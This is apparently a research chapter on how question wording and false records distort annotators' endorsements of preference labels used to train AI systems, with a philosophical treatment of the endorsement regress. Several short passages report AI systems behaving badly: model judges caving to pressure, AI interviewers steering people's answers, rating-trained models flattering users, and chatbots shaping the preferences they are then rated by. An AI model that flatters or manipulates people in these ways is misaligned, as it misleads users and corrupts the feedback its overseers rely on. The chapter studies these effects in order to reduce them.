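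An example in a question can sway the answer even when it isn't presented as an argument. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) studied approval of nudges, policies that steer people's choices without restricting them, such as automatic enrolment. Americans approved of the same kind of nudge more when the example served a political goal they supported than when it served one they opposed. Without a political example, the divide between left and right largely disappeared. The respondents were supposed to be judging the method, but their answers partly reflected what they thought of the goal it served.

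The same thing could happen to the annotator. Reliance seems the obvious standard if the developer illustrates the choice of question with a traveller who might be refused entry at the border, but helpfulness does if she uses a soup recipe. She could give both examples or ask about each kind of request separately. Asking separately would also suit an annotator who wants an exception for low-stakes requests.

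### A clean test

To isolate the effect of a meta-question's wording, the developer has to vary that wording and hold everything else constant. She can do this with a crossed design that randomly assigns each annotator to one of four combinations of two factors. The first factor is the wording of the labelling question. Half the annotators say which reply is more helpful, and half say which they would rather have relied on. The second factor is the wording of the meta-question. After labelling, all annotators see both labelling questions in random order. Half of each group then answers "Which question should we keep?" and the other half answers "Which question should we drop?"

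Exactly one question survives in either case, so the two meta-questions ask for the same decision. An annotator endorses reliance if he keeps that question or drops the other. Suppose 800 annotators take part, 200 in each cell, with these invented results:

| Labelled under | Endorsed reliance when asked what to keep | Endorsed reliance when asked what to drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More helpful" | 124 of 200 (62%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | 14 points |
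| "Rather have relied on" | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 points |

The *meta-wording effect* is the difference in endorsement rates between the two meta-questions, averaged over the two first-level wordings. Let *p* be the endorsement rate in a cell, with *H* and *R* for the helpfulness and reliance questions, and *K* and *D* for "keep" and "drop":

$$\Delta = \frac{(p_{HK} - p_{HD}) + (p_{RK} - p_{RD})}{2} = \frac{0.14 + 0.10}{2} = 0.12$$

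With *n* people in each cell, its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum \frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.2356 + 0.2496 + 0.21 + 0.24}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 to 19 points. The wording of the meta-question clearly affects the answers here, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The calculation assumes one endorsement per annotator. If each annotator gave ten, the developer would have to account for the similarity among each person's answers.

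In the same table, annotators who had labelled by reliance endorsed it more often, by 8 points under "keep" and 12 under "drop". The average difference is 10 points, with an interval of about 3 to 17. Labelling under a question seems to make people more attached to it, so a developer who asks only the people already using her preferred question would overestimate its support.

She might also wonder whether the meta-wording matters more to one group of labellers than to the other. The effects were 14 points in one group and 10 in the other, but the interval for the 4-point gap runs from about −9 to 17, which is too wide to tell whether the groups differ. Estimating that gap as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many people.

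With random assignment, the developer doesn't need the retest flip rate, which she did need when comparing one person's answers under two wordings. Careless answers are equally common in both groups on average, so they can't create a difference between the groups, but they can shrink one. If one answer in ten is the opposite of what the annotator meant, a true effect of 15 points appears as 12. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the average, so 12% is a minimum estimate of the share of people who would have answered differently under the other meta-question. To identify them, she would have to ask some people both versions, some days apart, and ask others the same version twice.

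Whether 12 points is too much depends on how she will use the answers. With the two groups of labellers pooled, reliance wins 66% to 34% under "keep" and 54% to 46% under "drop", so a simple majority gives the same result either way. But if she uses the endorsement share as the weight on the reliance answer, changing "keep" to "drop" lowers the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores from 0.66 to 0.16. If she had run only the cell with helpfulness labels and the "drop" question, reliance would have lost with 48%.

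She should decide in advance how large an effect she can tolerate. If the limit is 5 points, she can treat the two meta-questions as interchangeable only when the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, as the two displays in Bonn illustrate. She would need about 4,000 annotators to get an interval of three points either side of the estimate, which is a lot for one check but not for a standard question she plans to use on every project.

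The same design could settle part of the dispute over the axioms. Researchers could describe the same rules as "decision rules" to half the participants and as "choice assistants" to the other half, cross this with two ways of displaying the same lotteries, and keep the diagrams and the review identical. A separate experiment could add absurd rules for a random half. Researchers could also test Benjamin and colleagues' suggestion to replace "but" with "and" in reviews of conflicting answers, measuring the share of conflicts that people revise.

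If the effect is large, the developer shouldn't keep the meta-question that gives the answer she hoped for. She can rely on endorsements that an annotator gives under both versions of the question and treat the rest as unsettled, or publish the labels each version would produce.

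## Endorsing answers one never gave or was led to

Careful wording can't prevent every distorted endorsement. In a *false endorsement*, a person stands by an answer they didn't give, or by one that the check itself suggested. Suppose the annotator picked reply B, but a software error recorded A. When the developer shows him the record and asks whether he stands by it, he says yes and praises A's list of documents. She would treat A as his considered choice, although he picked B. Psychologists have staged this situation in experiments for about twenty years.

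### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women, asked which face was more attractive, and then asked for the reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs before asking for reasons, so people had to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, according to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Johansson, Hall and Chater's *Preference Change through Choice* (2011) reports that some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. According to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, unlimited viewing time raised detection to only about 25%, and most people missed the switch even when the faces looked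 very different.

People may not care much about a stranger's face, so the researchers also tried opinions. When they reversed answers in a survey on moral issues, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Johansson and colleagues asked passers-by in Malmö and Lund how they would vote and whether they agreed with 12 statements that divided left from right. The experimenter secretly covered the answers with a set that favoured the other side, then asked people to justify some of them. People noticed 20% of the altered answers and often argued fluently for positions they had just rejected. For 91% of them, the total score ended up on the other side of the political divide. (The chapter gives these percentages without the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise they are.)

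The effect has appeared in more than one laboratory and with more than one kind of choice. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports that other researchers found it when people choose between objects by touch. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people noticed at most 37.2% of the switches.

Wu's own experiment comes closest to AI labelling. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 switches (9%).

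In the other 91% of cases, people did not necessarily adopt the switched reply. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on its content. Another 34.5% fitted the reply the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to fit either one ("Good response. I like it"). Similarly, in the financial study, 20% of responses from people who missed a switch implied a changed preference, while 62% kept to the original one. Some of Wu's workers probably wrote from memory without rereading the page, which showed a single reply and no reminder of the other. Others noticed a switch but never objected during the task, and nine of them described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

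The switch came after the choice, so a normal dataset would still contain the original answer, and the experiment also doesn't show that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong. The risk arises when a developer replaces that answer with an endorsement of a faulty record. Faulty records also occur without deliberate switching. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. The corrected ratings favoured a different reply in nearly half of the examples.

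The damage depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping a random 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores almost eliminated the reward signal, whereas swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People also answer least consistently on close pairs, so an endorsement check will revisit those pairs most often.

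### Whether preferences follow the record

False endorsements matter more because their effects can last after the check ends. In a later version of the face experiment, people saw the same pairs again. They chose their original face 93% of the time when nobody had switched it, but only 56% after a switch. In the election study, 10% of participants changed sides in their voting intention, and another 22% went from firm support for one side to undecided.

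The risky-choice experiment gives more detail. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences*, recruited 240 people from a UK survey panel. Each person made 63 hypothetical choices between a gamble and a sure sum, with either gains or losses at stake. They then saw every choice again with a record of what they had picked and confirmed it by choosing once more. For half of them, the record was always false. Finally, everyone made the choices a third time without any record. The table gives the share of preferences that were cautious:

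| | First choices, false-record group | With the false record on screen | Final choices, false-record group | Final choices, true-record group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 85% | 68% | 73% | 87% |
| Losses | 24% | 51% | 40% | 24% |

When the records were true, people's choices did not change significantly between the first round and the confirmation. Kusev and colleagues do not report a detection rate, but the 2011 chapter describes an earlier account of such an experiment in which "very few" people noticed.

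Confusion could also explain these shifts. The false record always contradicted the person's first choice, so someone who became confused and began to answer at random would also seem to move towards it. All the shifts in the table are towards 50%, as is the fall from 93% to 56% in the face experiment. But confusion can't easily explain why people, when they later rated the photographs one at a time, tended to score the face they had rejected above the one they had chosen.

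An older claim behind these results is that choosing something makes people like it more, which psychologists call *choice-induced preference change*. In the traditional test, people rate a set of items, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. But someone might slightly prefer one of two paintings and happen to rate them the same. They will probably choose the one they prefer and rate it higher the next time, even though their taste never changed.

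Newer experiments avoid this problem by making the choice uninformative. Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed nonsense words, and the destinations appeared only afterwards, with one marked as the person's choice. People then rated that destination higher than before, apparently just because they believed they had chosen it. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, had people choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Afterwards, people were more likely to agree with whatever view on abortion, immigration or trade their candidate turned out to hold.

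The best evidence against the effect comes from *Does choice change preferences?*, a large preregistered online experiment with real-money lotteries. It randomised people's first choices without deceiving them and found no sign that choosing changed their preferences. Real money may have made these participants more careful than Kusev's, who received a flat £1 whatever they chose. But nobody in the lottery experiment saw a false record, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Most labelling resembles Kusev's setting, because an annotator usually earns the same whichever reply he picks. A developer should therefore assume that a false record can affect later labels, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

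### Why people stand by the wrong answer

The simplest reason is that people trust the record. In the election study, people who noticed an altered answer almost always assumed they had misread the question. To measure this trust, the developer can plant a few false records and compare how often annotators endorse false and true ones. If they endorse 90% of true records and 70% of false ones, an endorsement is weak evidence of what the person originally answered.

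Planted records may change the preferences the developer wants to measure, so she should use them only at the end of a session and keep the resulting endorsements out of the training data. Before the annotator leaves, she should explain what she did, show him his real answers and let him withdraw his data. Both Wu and Kusev's team debriefed their participants. It also helps to ask him, before he sees any record, what he chose, since a person who has forgotten his choice can't notice a switch. The financial study included a memory test for this reason.

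A wish to appear consistent can distort endorsements even when the record is accurate. The annotator may have come to prefer B but defend A because he has already said A. The developer can hide the earlier answer from a random half of annotators and ask them the question again. If those who see their earlier answers repeat them more often, seeing the record affects their answers, either because they feel loyal to it or because they simply rely on it. She can reduce the pressure by offering options such as "I see it differently now", "both answers have merit" and "I don't know", which let people depart from the record without admitting a mistake. If she offers these options to only some annotators, chosen at random, she can see how many endorsements depended on not having them.

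People may also guess what the questioner wants. An annotator might take "Do you stand by this?" as a hint that he shouldn't, or find it rude to tell a researcher that her record is wrong. Placebo reviews don't identify people who accept a false record out of politeness, so the developer should also ask them privately afterwards whether anything looked wrong.

Johansson and colleagues argue that a wish to please can't explain their election result. Participants had marked their voting intention at the start, and anyone trying to look good would have marked the same point again at the end. This argument is reasonable for the change in voting intentions but weaker for the altered answers, because the experimenter was standing there waiting for an explanation.

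Language models can reject a false record of their choices and still defer to a questioner. Wu tested fifteen models, most of them now outdated, as judges of chatbot replies. When Wu calmly told them that they had picked the other reply, nine of them almost never accepted the claim. But when Wu correctly named their choice, called the other reply much better and suggested that they reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with a model therefore has to test both whether it accepts false claims about its choices and whether it changes its answers under pressure.

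### Standing by an old instruction

An AI system that acts for someone over several years will need to check whether their instructions still hold. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) ran such a check with 530 people from the original PRISM study. In 2023, they had described in their own words how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, they saw their text again and rated the statement "The answer I gave in the previous study still represents my preferences," and 92% agreed or strongly agreed.

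They could then edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 of them (46.8%) did. Only 42 people had not agreed that their old answer still represented them, so at least 206 agreed and then changed the answer. Many edits were small, and some only corrected spelling or grammar. Still, "agree" evidently meant something like "close enough" to many participants, and editing revealed details that the rating had missed.

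Kirk and colleagues treat the result as support for using the 2023 texts to personalise a chatbot in 2025. That seems fair, since few people found their text badly out of date. The result is weaker evidence that their preferences were stable. Everyone saw a text labelled as their own, and many such texts contain requests almost anybody would accept, such as honesty and politeness. The researchers also compared the topics in the old and edited texts and found that only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. But people were editing an existing text, so every topic they left alone counted as unchanged, and they might have written something quite different from scratch.

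A switched-record control would show how much the 92% agreement depends on people reading their own text. The researchers could randomly assign people to three groups: one sees their own text, the second sees a stranger's text labelled as their own, and the third sees a stranger's text labelled as a stranger's. Suppose agreement is 92%, 80% and 70%, respectively. The 10-point gap between the second and third groups would be the effect of the label, and the 12-point gap between the first and second would be the effect of the content being their own. If all three groups agreed about equally often, the 92% would be almost no evidence of stable personal preferences. The second group would need a full debriefing, and no AI system should act on their answers.

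### Adopting an agent's answer

Some systems go further and suggest the answer. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it in an interview. Each participant then answered three questions about energy policy and services and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the agent again.

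Four of the 12 participants called an agent's answer "better" than their own, and some changed their view to match it. At the end, 10 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. However, the agents had mixed success in matching participants' answers to new questions. The agents never chose a neutral option, though participants sometimes did. When a participant and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, the agent was always in favour and the participant against.

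Fell suggests several reasons for this misplaced trust. People had seen only a few tests, and most of those ended well because Fell had fixed the failures. They may have accepted general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes (the Barnum effect). Some may also have liked the more considerate person the agent described. One participant wanted help with energy bills to depend on when people used power, partly to stop them sitting in front of the television all day. The agent pointed out that this could be hard on some households, and the participant then said the agent had captured everything he or she would want.

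The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is. Not every change of mind is a false endorsement. One participant who opposed automatic control of appliances realised, after reading the agent's answer, that they really objected to control by an outside company. This participant seems to have discovered a useful distinction. Researchers could tell such cases from mere persuasion by showing a random half of participants an equally polished answer that takes the opposite side. If people call whichever answer they see "better", they are responding to its eloquence. Asking a new question a week later, without the agent's text, would show whether the change lasted.

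### Steering without a false statement

An interviewer can lead someone to an endorsement using only true records and neutral questions. Suppose the annotator's answers conflict on six pairs of replies. Three pairs concern a residence permit, a medicine and a tax deadline, where a wrong answer could do harm. The other three concern soup, a birthday poem and a film. If an AI interviewer shows him only the first three and then asks for a general rule, he will probably say that reliance should decide. If it shows him only the other three, he may well choose helpfulness. Both answers would be honest, but each would reflect only the conflicts he was shown.

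Order can matter even if he eventually sees all six. After he has settled three serious cases by reliance, he may apply the same rule to the soup to be consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found a similar pattern in prices. They had people think about the digits of their social security number before saying what they would pay for goods such as wine. The digits influenced the first price, and later prices followed from it in an orderly way. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because the answers were consistent with each other but had an arbitrary starting point.

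The interviewer can also steer the results by choosing which cases to reopen, even though a transcript of any single question would look fair. Suppose the annotator has no settled view and picks reliance half the time. If the interviewer asks again only about the pairs where he picked helpfulness, he will have picked reliance for 75% of all pairs after one extra round and 87.5% after two.

An AI interviewer could learn to lead people to answers without anyone intending it. A developer might reward it for leaving few conflicts unresolved, and it could learn to show the cases that produce quick agreement. Rewarding it for high ratings could instead teach it to flatter people and agree with them. In *PRISM-X*, models trained on people's ratings flattered and agreed with users more, and people gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this behaviour.

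The developer can prevent most of this steering by using a random draw, instead of the interviewer, to choose which conflicts each annotator sees and in what order. The draw should keep serious and trivial requests in the same proportions as in the whole dataset. If she reopens cases, she should do so equally often whichever way the annotator settled them. She can then compare annotators who saw serious cases first with those who saw trivial ones first. If the two groups endorsed very different rules, the order of the questions would have helped to produce their answers. She should also keep a list of the conflicts each annotator never saw, because the transcript won't record them.

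## The argument that every endorsement needs another

The annotator says that the question about reliance, which favours reply B, should decide. A sceptic can then raise the regress problem by asking what backs that endorsement.

Say that an answer has *authority* when the developer may train on it as what the annotator wants, and not merely as a product of how she asked. The sceptic's argument then runs:

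1. An answer that depends on the wording of the question has authority only if the person endorses it.
2. An endorsement is itself an answer, given under some wording.
3. Whatever cast doubt on the first answer casts the same doubt on the endorsement.

Therefore no finite number of checks gives the first answer authority.

Suppose the developer stops after five layers. By premises 2 and 3, the endorsement at layer 5 is as doubtful as the first answer, so by premise 1 it needs an endorsement at layer 6, which it doesn't have. Layer 5 therefore has no authority to pass on to layer 4, layer 4 has none to pass on to layer 3, and so on down to the label. Stopping at layer 50 would make no difference. This reasoning assumes, without saying so, that an endorsement can pass on only the authority it already has.

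The argument also treats a possible dependence on wording as if it were an observed one. The developer knows that the annotator's first answers depend on the wording because she has seen both of them. She knows only that another wording might have changed his endorsement. If that possibility were enough to remove an answer's authority, no answer to any question would have authority, and the problem would not be specific to endorsement checks. So the sceptic needs some reason to think that endorsements do vary with their wording.

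### Frankfurt's hierarchy and Watson's objection

The regress comes from a debate about free will. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people, unlike other animals, can want to have or not to have certain desires. A desire to do something is first-order, and a desire about one's own desires is second-order. His main example is an unwilling drug addict, who wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. By taking sides, the addict makes that desire more truly his own, and if the craving wins anyway, he can say that it moved him against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, might have the same two first-order desires and not care which wins.

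A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The annotator's statement that reliance should decide the label has the same form. A developer who asked the annotator whether he is glad that he enjoys confident replies would learn something different, because he could be glad and still not want that enjoyment to determine the label.

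Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. He also recognized the regress. Second-order desires can conflict just as first-order ones do, there is no theoretical limit to the number of levels, and only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep a person from forming ever higher ones. His solution was a decisive commitment. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly insist that the question doesn't arise.

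Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether the commitment implicitly creates an endless series of confirming desires or makes the further questions pointless, but the difference matters for the regress argument. An endless series would supply all the endorsements the sceptic demands, although no developer could ever observe them. If the questions are pointless, the sceptic was wrong to demand those endorsements.

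Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found neither version convincing. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A person can be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and not care which of them wins. If he makes a decisive commitment, he only refuses to go to a higher level, which Watson calls arbitrary. On this argument, the annotator's endorsement doesn't settle the conflict in favour of B merely because it is one level above his answers, or because it and his answer about reliance make two in favour of B and one against.

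Watson's own view is that some wants come from what a person values and others don't. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. People deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should win. Once they have an answer, they want the corresponding desire to win because of it. So the developer might do better to ask about the traveller than about the annotator's preferences. If the annotator says that B is better because the traveller might not be allowed back into the country, he has given a reason for the label, and the same reason explains why he wants reliance to count.

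This view also limits the regress. A person can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of others, so he cannot step back from all of them at once. But Watson allows that the remaining values may conflict in ways that nothing resolves. He also notes that a strong desire can temporarily influence what someone judges to be good, and that people express attitudes left over from their upbringing in the language of values ("divorce is wicked"). He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends the person would articulate in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment". The developer still has to find such a moment and decide how to word the question.

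Frankfurt tried again in an essay from 1987, which appeared the next year in a collection of his work as *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). He compares the person who reflects on his desires to someone who checks a sum. The second calculation could be wrong too, and so could the hundredth, and no position in the series makes a result final. Yet it isn't arbitrary to stop once you are confident that any further accurate check would give the same result. In the same way, a commitment is decisive if the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would make him change his mind. (Frankfurt adds that someone may also reasonably stop when more checking would cost more than it is worth.)

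This is a better answer than the one from 1971, because the commitment now includes a forecast that could turn out false, but it is less secure than it looks. A sum has a correct result whether or not anyone checks it, which may not be true of the annotator's preference, and someone who has never noticed the effect of wording will confidently expect no conflict. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists the notions that Frankfurt successively introduced to stop the ascent (decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction) and questions how far they succeed. A developer can at least test the forecast by asking annotators how likely they are to give the same endorsement next week under a different wording, then asking for the endorsement again in that wording a week later. The participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment were poor at predicting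 whether their choices or their instructions would represent them better, so she shouldn't assume the forecasts are accurate.

Holton (2009), in *Identification*, explains Frankfurt's later use of "identification" as acceptance, which needn't involve endorsing the desire. An annotator might accept that confident replies appeal to him, as a fact about the kind of person he is, without wanting this to influence a chatbot. If the developer asks only whether he "stands by" his answer, a yes could mean that he accepts the preference or that he endorses it.

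### Endorsement as evidence or as the source of authority

According to premise 1, an answer gets its authority from endorsement. But perhaps the annotator already has a preference, and his two answers and his endorsement are all imperfect evidence of it. Each could then be evidence without further endorsement, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature without a second thermometer to confirm it.

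Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer initially thinks it equally likely that the annotator prefers A or B. Among people who prefer B, 80% endorse the question about reliance, and among people who prefer A, 40% do. Once he endorses it, the probability that he prefers B is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

A second check with the same rates and independent errors would raise the probability to 0.80. If the second check repeated the errors of the first, the probability would stay at 0.67. On this view, the first check is useful even if nobody runs another, and further checks help only to the extent that their errors differ from those of earlier checks.

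The regress returns in a milder form, because the developer has to estimate the 80% and the 40%. To do this, she has to compare endorsements with a better measure of what people prefer, such as their choices after reviewing both answers, and the wording of that review could also affect their choices. But this measure only has to be more accurate than the endorsements, not infallible. She can also compare it with measures that have different weaknesses, such as which reply people act on when they face the problem themselves.

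An endorsement also can't be evidence of a settled preference unless the annotator has one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that settled preferences underlie people's inconsistent choices, and an annotator who made up both answers on the spot may not have such a preference.

Other conflicts are about facts. The annotator may have picked A because he believed its confident "yes" to the question about travelling. Wanting that belief to guide him wouldn't make it better supported. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) considers extending Frankfurt's test to beliefs, so that a belief is a person's own if she desires to have it, and finds the result implausible, though its own account does give a crucial role to a higher-order belief. The developer should settle this kind of conflict by looking up the rules on residence permits.

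If there is no prior preference and no fact to look up, the endorsement may be better understood as a decision. Someone who signs a contract doesn't have to sign a second document to make the first signature count. Whether it counts depends on whether the signer understood the contract and whether anyone deceived or pressured her. Similarly, the developer can make sure, without asking for another endorsement, that the annotator saw an accurate record of his answers, knew how she would use his decision, and could have answered "neither". The decision gets its authority from these conditions, which contradicts the argument's unstated assumption that authority must come from a higher endorsement.

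I would expect a defender of the regress to reply that wording is one of those conditions, and a misleading contract doesn't bind anyone.

That is true of misleading wordings, but some people will decide differently when asked "Which question should we keep?" than when asked "Which question should we drop?", though neither wording is misleading. Whichever decision the annotator made would then be binding. The developer could rely on it, but she couldn't present it as a discovery about what he had wanted all along.

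### Endorsements that hold under every wording tried

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since nobody can ask for an endorsement without choosing a wording. But the answer need not depend on the wording. Someone whose suitcase has gone missing will say she wants it back however the airline puts the question. If the annotator endorses reliance under "keep" and under "drop", and again when the developer reverses the order of the two questions, she has some reason to think that the wording isn't responsible for her answer.

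How much reason depends on how many wordings she tries. Suppose she draws *k* wordings at random from a large pool, and a share *q* of the pool would have led him to endorse helpfulness instead. If he answers each one afresh, the chance that he endorses reliance every time is

$$(1-q)^k$$

If 30% of the wordings in the pool would reverse an endorsement (*q* = 30%), the chance that it holds under every wording tried is 49% for two wordings, 17% for five and 3% for ten. Agreement across two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the endorsement is stable. In practice, the annotator will also remember what he said a minute ago and repeat it, which makes agreement even weaker evidence. Spreading the wordings over several days would help, as would giving different wordings to different annotators.

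The pool of wordings is a bigger worry than the number of draws from it. The developer wrote the wordings, and they may share a slant she hasn't noticed. For example, all of them might present helpfulness and reliance as conflicting, or mention a traveller at a border. The sceptic can always say that the next wording might change the answer, but at some point it seems fair to ask the sceptic to produce one that does. Until then, the developer can say which wordings she tried and that the endorsement held under all of them.

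### Whether the meta-question is less sensitive

According to premise 3, the endorsement inherits the doubt about the first answer, but whether it does depends on what caused the doubt. In the disease problem, one description draws attention to the people saved and the other to the people who die. A question that shows both descriptions together removes that cause. This may be why most of Frisch's students answered the two versions differently but few thought they should.

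However, Frisch worded her question about the two versions in only one way, so her study doesn't show how much another wording would have changed participants' views. A meta-question can also introduce new influences, such as an example or a one-sided argument. The experiments on the axioms of choice suggest that endorsements can shift considerably when researchers ask for them differently. Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim that may be true of some pairs of questions and false of others.

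Suppose that 30% of labels would change if the developer reworded the labelling question, and that only 10% of endorsements would change if she reworded the meta-question. Labels that follow the endorsements then depend less on her choice of words than the original labels did. If 40% of endorsements would change, the check has made matters worse. In neither case is authority all or nothing, as the regress argument requires. (Whether the gains continue at higher layers is a separate question, and it has a mathematical answer under some assumptions.)

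Low sensitivity isn't enough, because even a vague question can have it. Nearly everyone would agree, under any wording, that a chatbot should give good answers, but this doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. The developer needs a meta-question that is steadier than the labelling question and specific enough to settle the conflict. It is hard to get both, because "go by reliance" is specific but invites exceptions, and replacing it with "go by whatever serves the user" removes the exceptions but leaves the label open.

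### Mutual support

In the regress argument, support comes only from the layer above. The philosopher John Rawls described a different arrangement in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases, leaving out those made hesitantly, in fear or with something to gain. He looks for principles that fit these judgements, then gives up judgements or changes principles until the two agree. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Any judgement or principle in it can be revised, and each gets its support from how well it fits the others.

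The annotator could do this with his labels. He starts from the rule that reliance should decide, and it gives the answer he wants for residence permits and medicines. For a birthday poem, the rule favors the dull, safe version, so he adds an exception for low stakes. Then he finds that he once preferred a charming reply about picking wild mushrooms to a more careful one. The exception clearly doesn't cover mushrooms, so this time he changes the label and keeps the rule. He used his judgment about the poem to correct the rule, then used the rule to correct a label, without needing a higher-level endorsement for either change.

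The philosopher T. M. Scanlon mentions a similar possibility. A desire might be truly ours because of the part it plays in how we live, or because it fits with the other things we want, even if we never freely adopted it.

But the annotator's labels and his rule can be consistent and still be wrong. If long replies always impress him, the two may agree perfectly because they share the same bias. He might also have reached a different equilibrium if he had seen the mushrooms before the poem. And seeking consistency can push people to give up conflicts that they have good reason to keep. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* makes this objection to wholeheartedness, Frankfurt's ideal of an undivided will, because the ideal treats ambivalence as a defect. An annotator who sees real merit in both replies shouldn't have to stop seeing it to make his labels consistent.

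### The judgement of a later self

Another proposal is to let the person judge afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help to form people's preferences, so developers can't treat those preferences as a fixed target. They describe an interaction as a trajectory, *τ*, which records the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the system's actions and the way it presents things at each step. One of their conditions, *reflective endorsement*, evaluates the whole trajectory by the preferences the person has at the end, *θ*<sub>T</sub>:

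$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\,\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

*D* measures dissatisfaction in hindsight and must stay within a tolerance, *ε*. It is high if the person would by then prefer some readily available change to what happened. In the travel case, the developer would ask the user some time later whether she was glad to have received B.

The answer depends on when the developer asks. After an hour, the user may be annoyed that B sent her to the immigration office. After a month, she may be grateful, having learned that the office would have refused her re-entry. After ten years, she may not care. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their standard depends on the chosen time horizon, and mention a longer window as an alternative. They leave open how to elicit the later judgement. If the developer asks for it in words, her reply will be another answer given under a particular wording.

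The system also partly shapes a person's later self. A chatbot that gradually taught its users to love confident answers could earn their sincere approval for having done so. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a condition of *bounded influence*, which limits how far the preferences people would be expected to develop with the system can differ from those they would develop under a baseline, both in total and at any one step. Someone has to choose the baseline, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They point out that a baseline without intervention works badly for a person already heading towards addiction. Their paper is a sketch without experiments, and they acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes in preference count as improvements.

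### A plain decision to stop

The developer can also decide that one review and one meta-question are enough. Legal systems set a similar limit. A final court's ruling stands because there is no further appeal, even though its judges can be wrong.

Watson's charge of arbitrariness fits this case best. If layer 1 favours B and layer 2 would have favoured A, a developer who wants B can stop after layer 1. Fixing the number of layers before she sees any answers would prevent this and make the procedure fair, but it would not make the result any more the annotator's own. Frankfurt's decisive commitment was at least made by the person whose desires were in question. To come closer to it, the developer could let the annotator say when he has finished, and record whether he stopped because he was sure or because he was tired. Her budget and his time may be good reasons to stop, but they are not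 evidence of what he prefers.

### What the developer may claim

Each reply to the regress supports a different claim about the same check, and each claim needs its own support:

| Reply | What the developer may claim | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement is evidence | The endorsement makes it more likely, by a stated amount, that the annotator prefers B | How often endorsements match a better measure, such as choices after review |
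| Endorsement is a decision | The annotator authorised her to use B | He saw accurate records, understood the effect and could refuse |
| It holds under every wording tried | These wordings did not change the endorsement | The full list of wordings and how she chose them |
| The meta-question is less sensitive | The labels now depend less on her choice of words | The effect of rewording on both questions |
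| No further conflict is expected | The annotator expected to give the same answer again | How often such forecasts came true |
| Mutual support | His labels and his rule fit together | Which labels and rules he changed to make them fit |
| Later self | The user still approved after a stated time | Why she chose that time, and how far the system had influenced the user |
| Plain decision | She followed a procedure that she had fixed in advance | The procedure, with its date |

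For the travel question, she might write: "We recorded B because the annotator chose the question about reliance under two wordings, a week apart, after seeing both of his earlier answers. He made an exception for low-stakes requests. We had planned no further checks." Her note would include a decision, a limited test of wording and a stopping rule. She would need figures on how well such endorsements predict what people choose after review before adding that he probably preferred B all along.

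## Whether repeated checks converge

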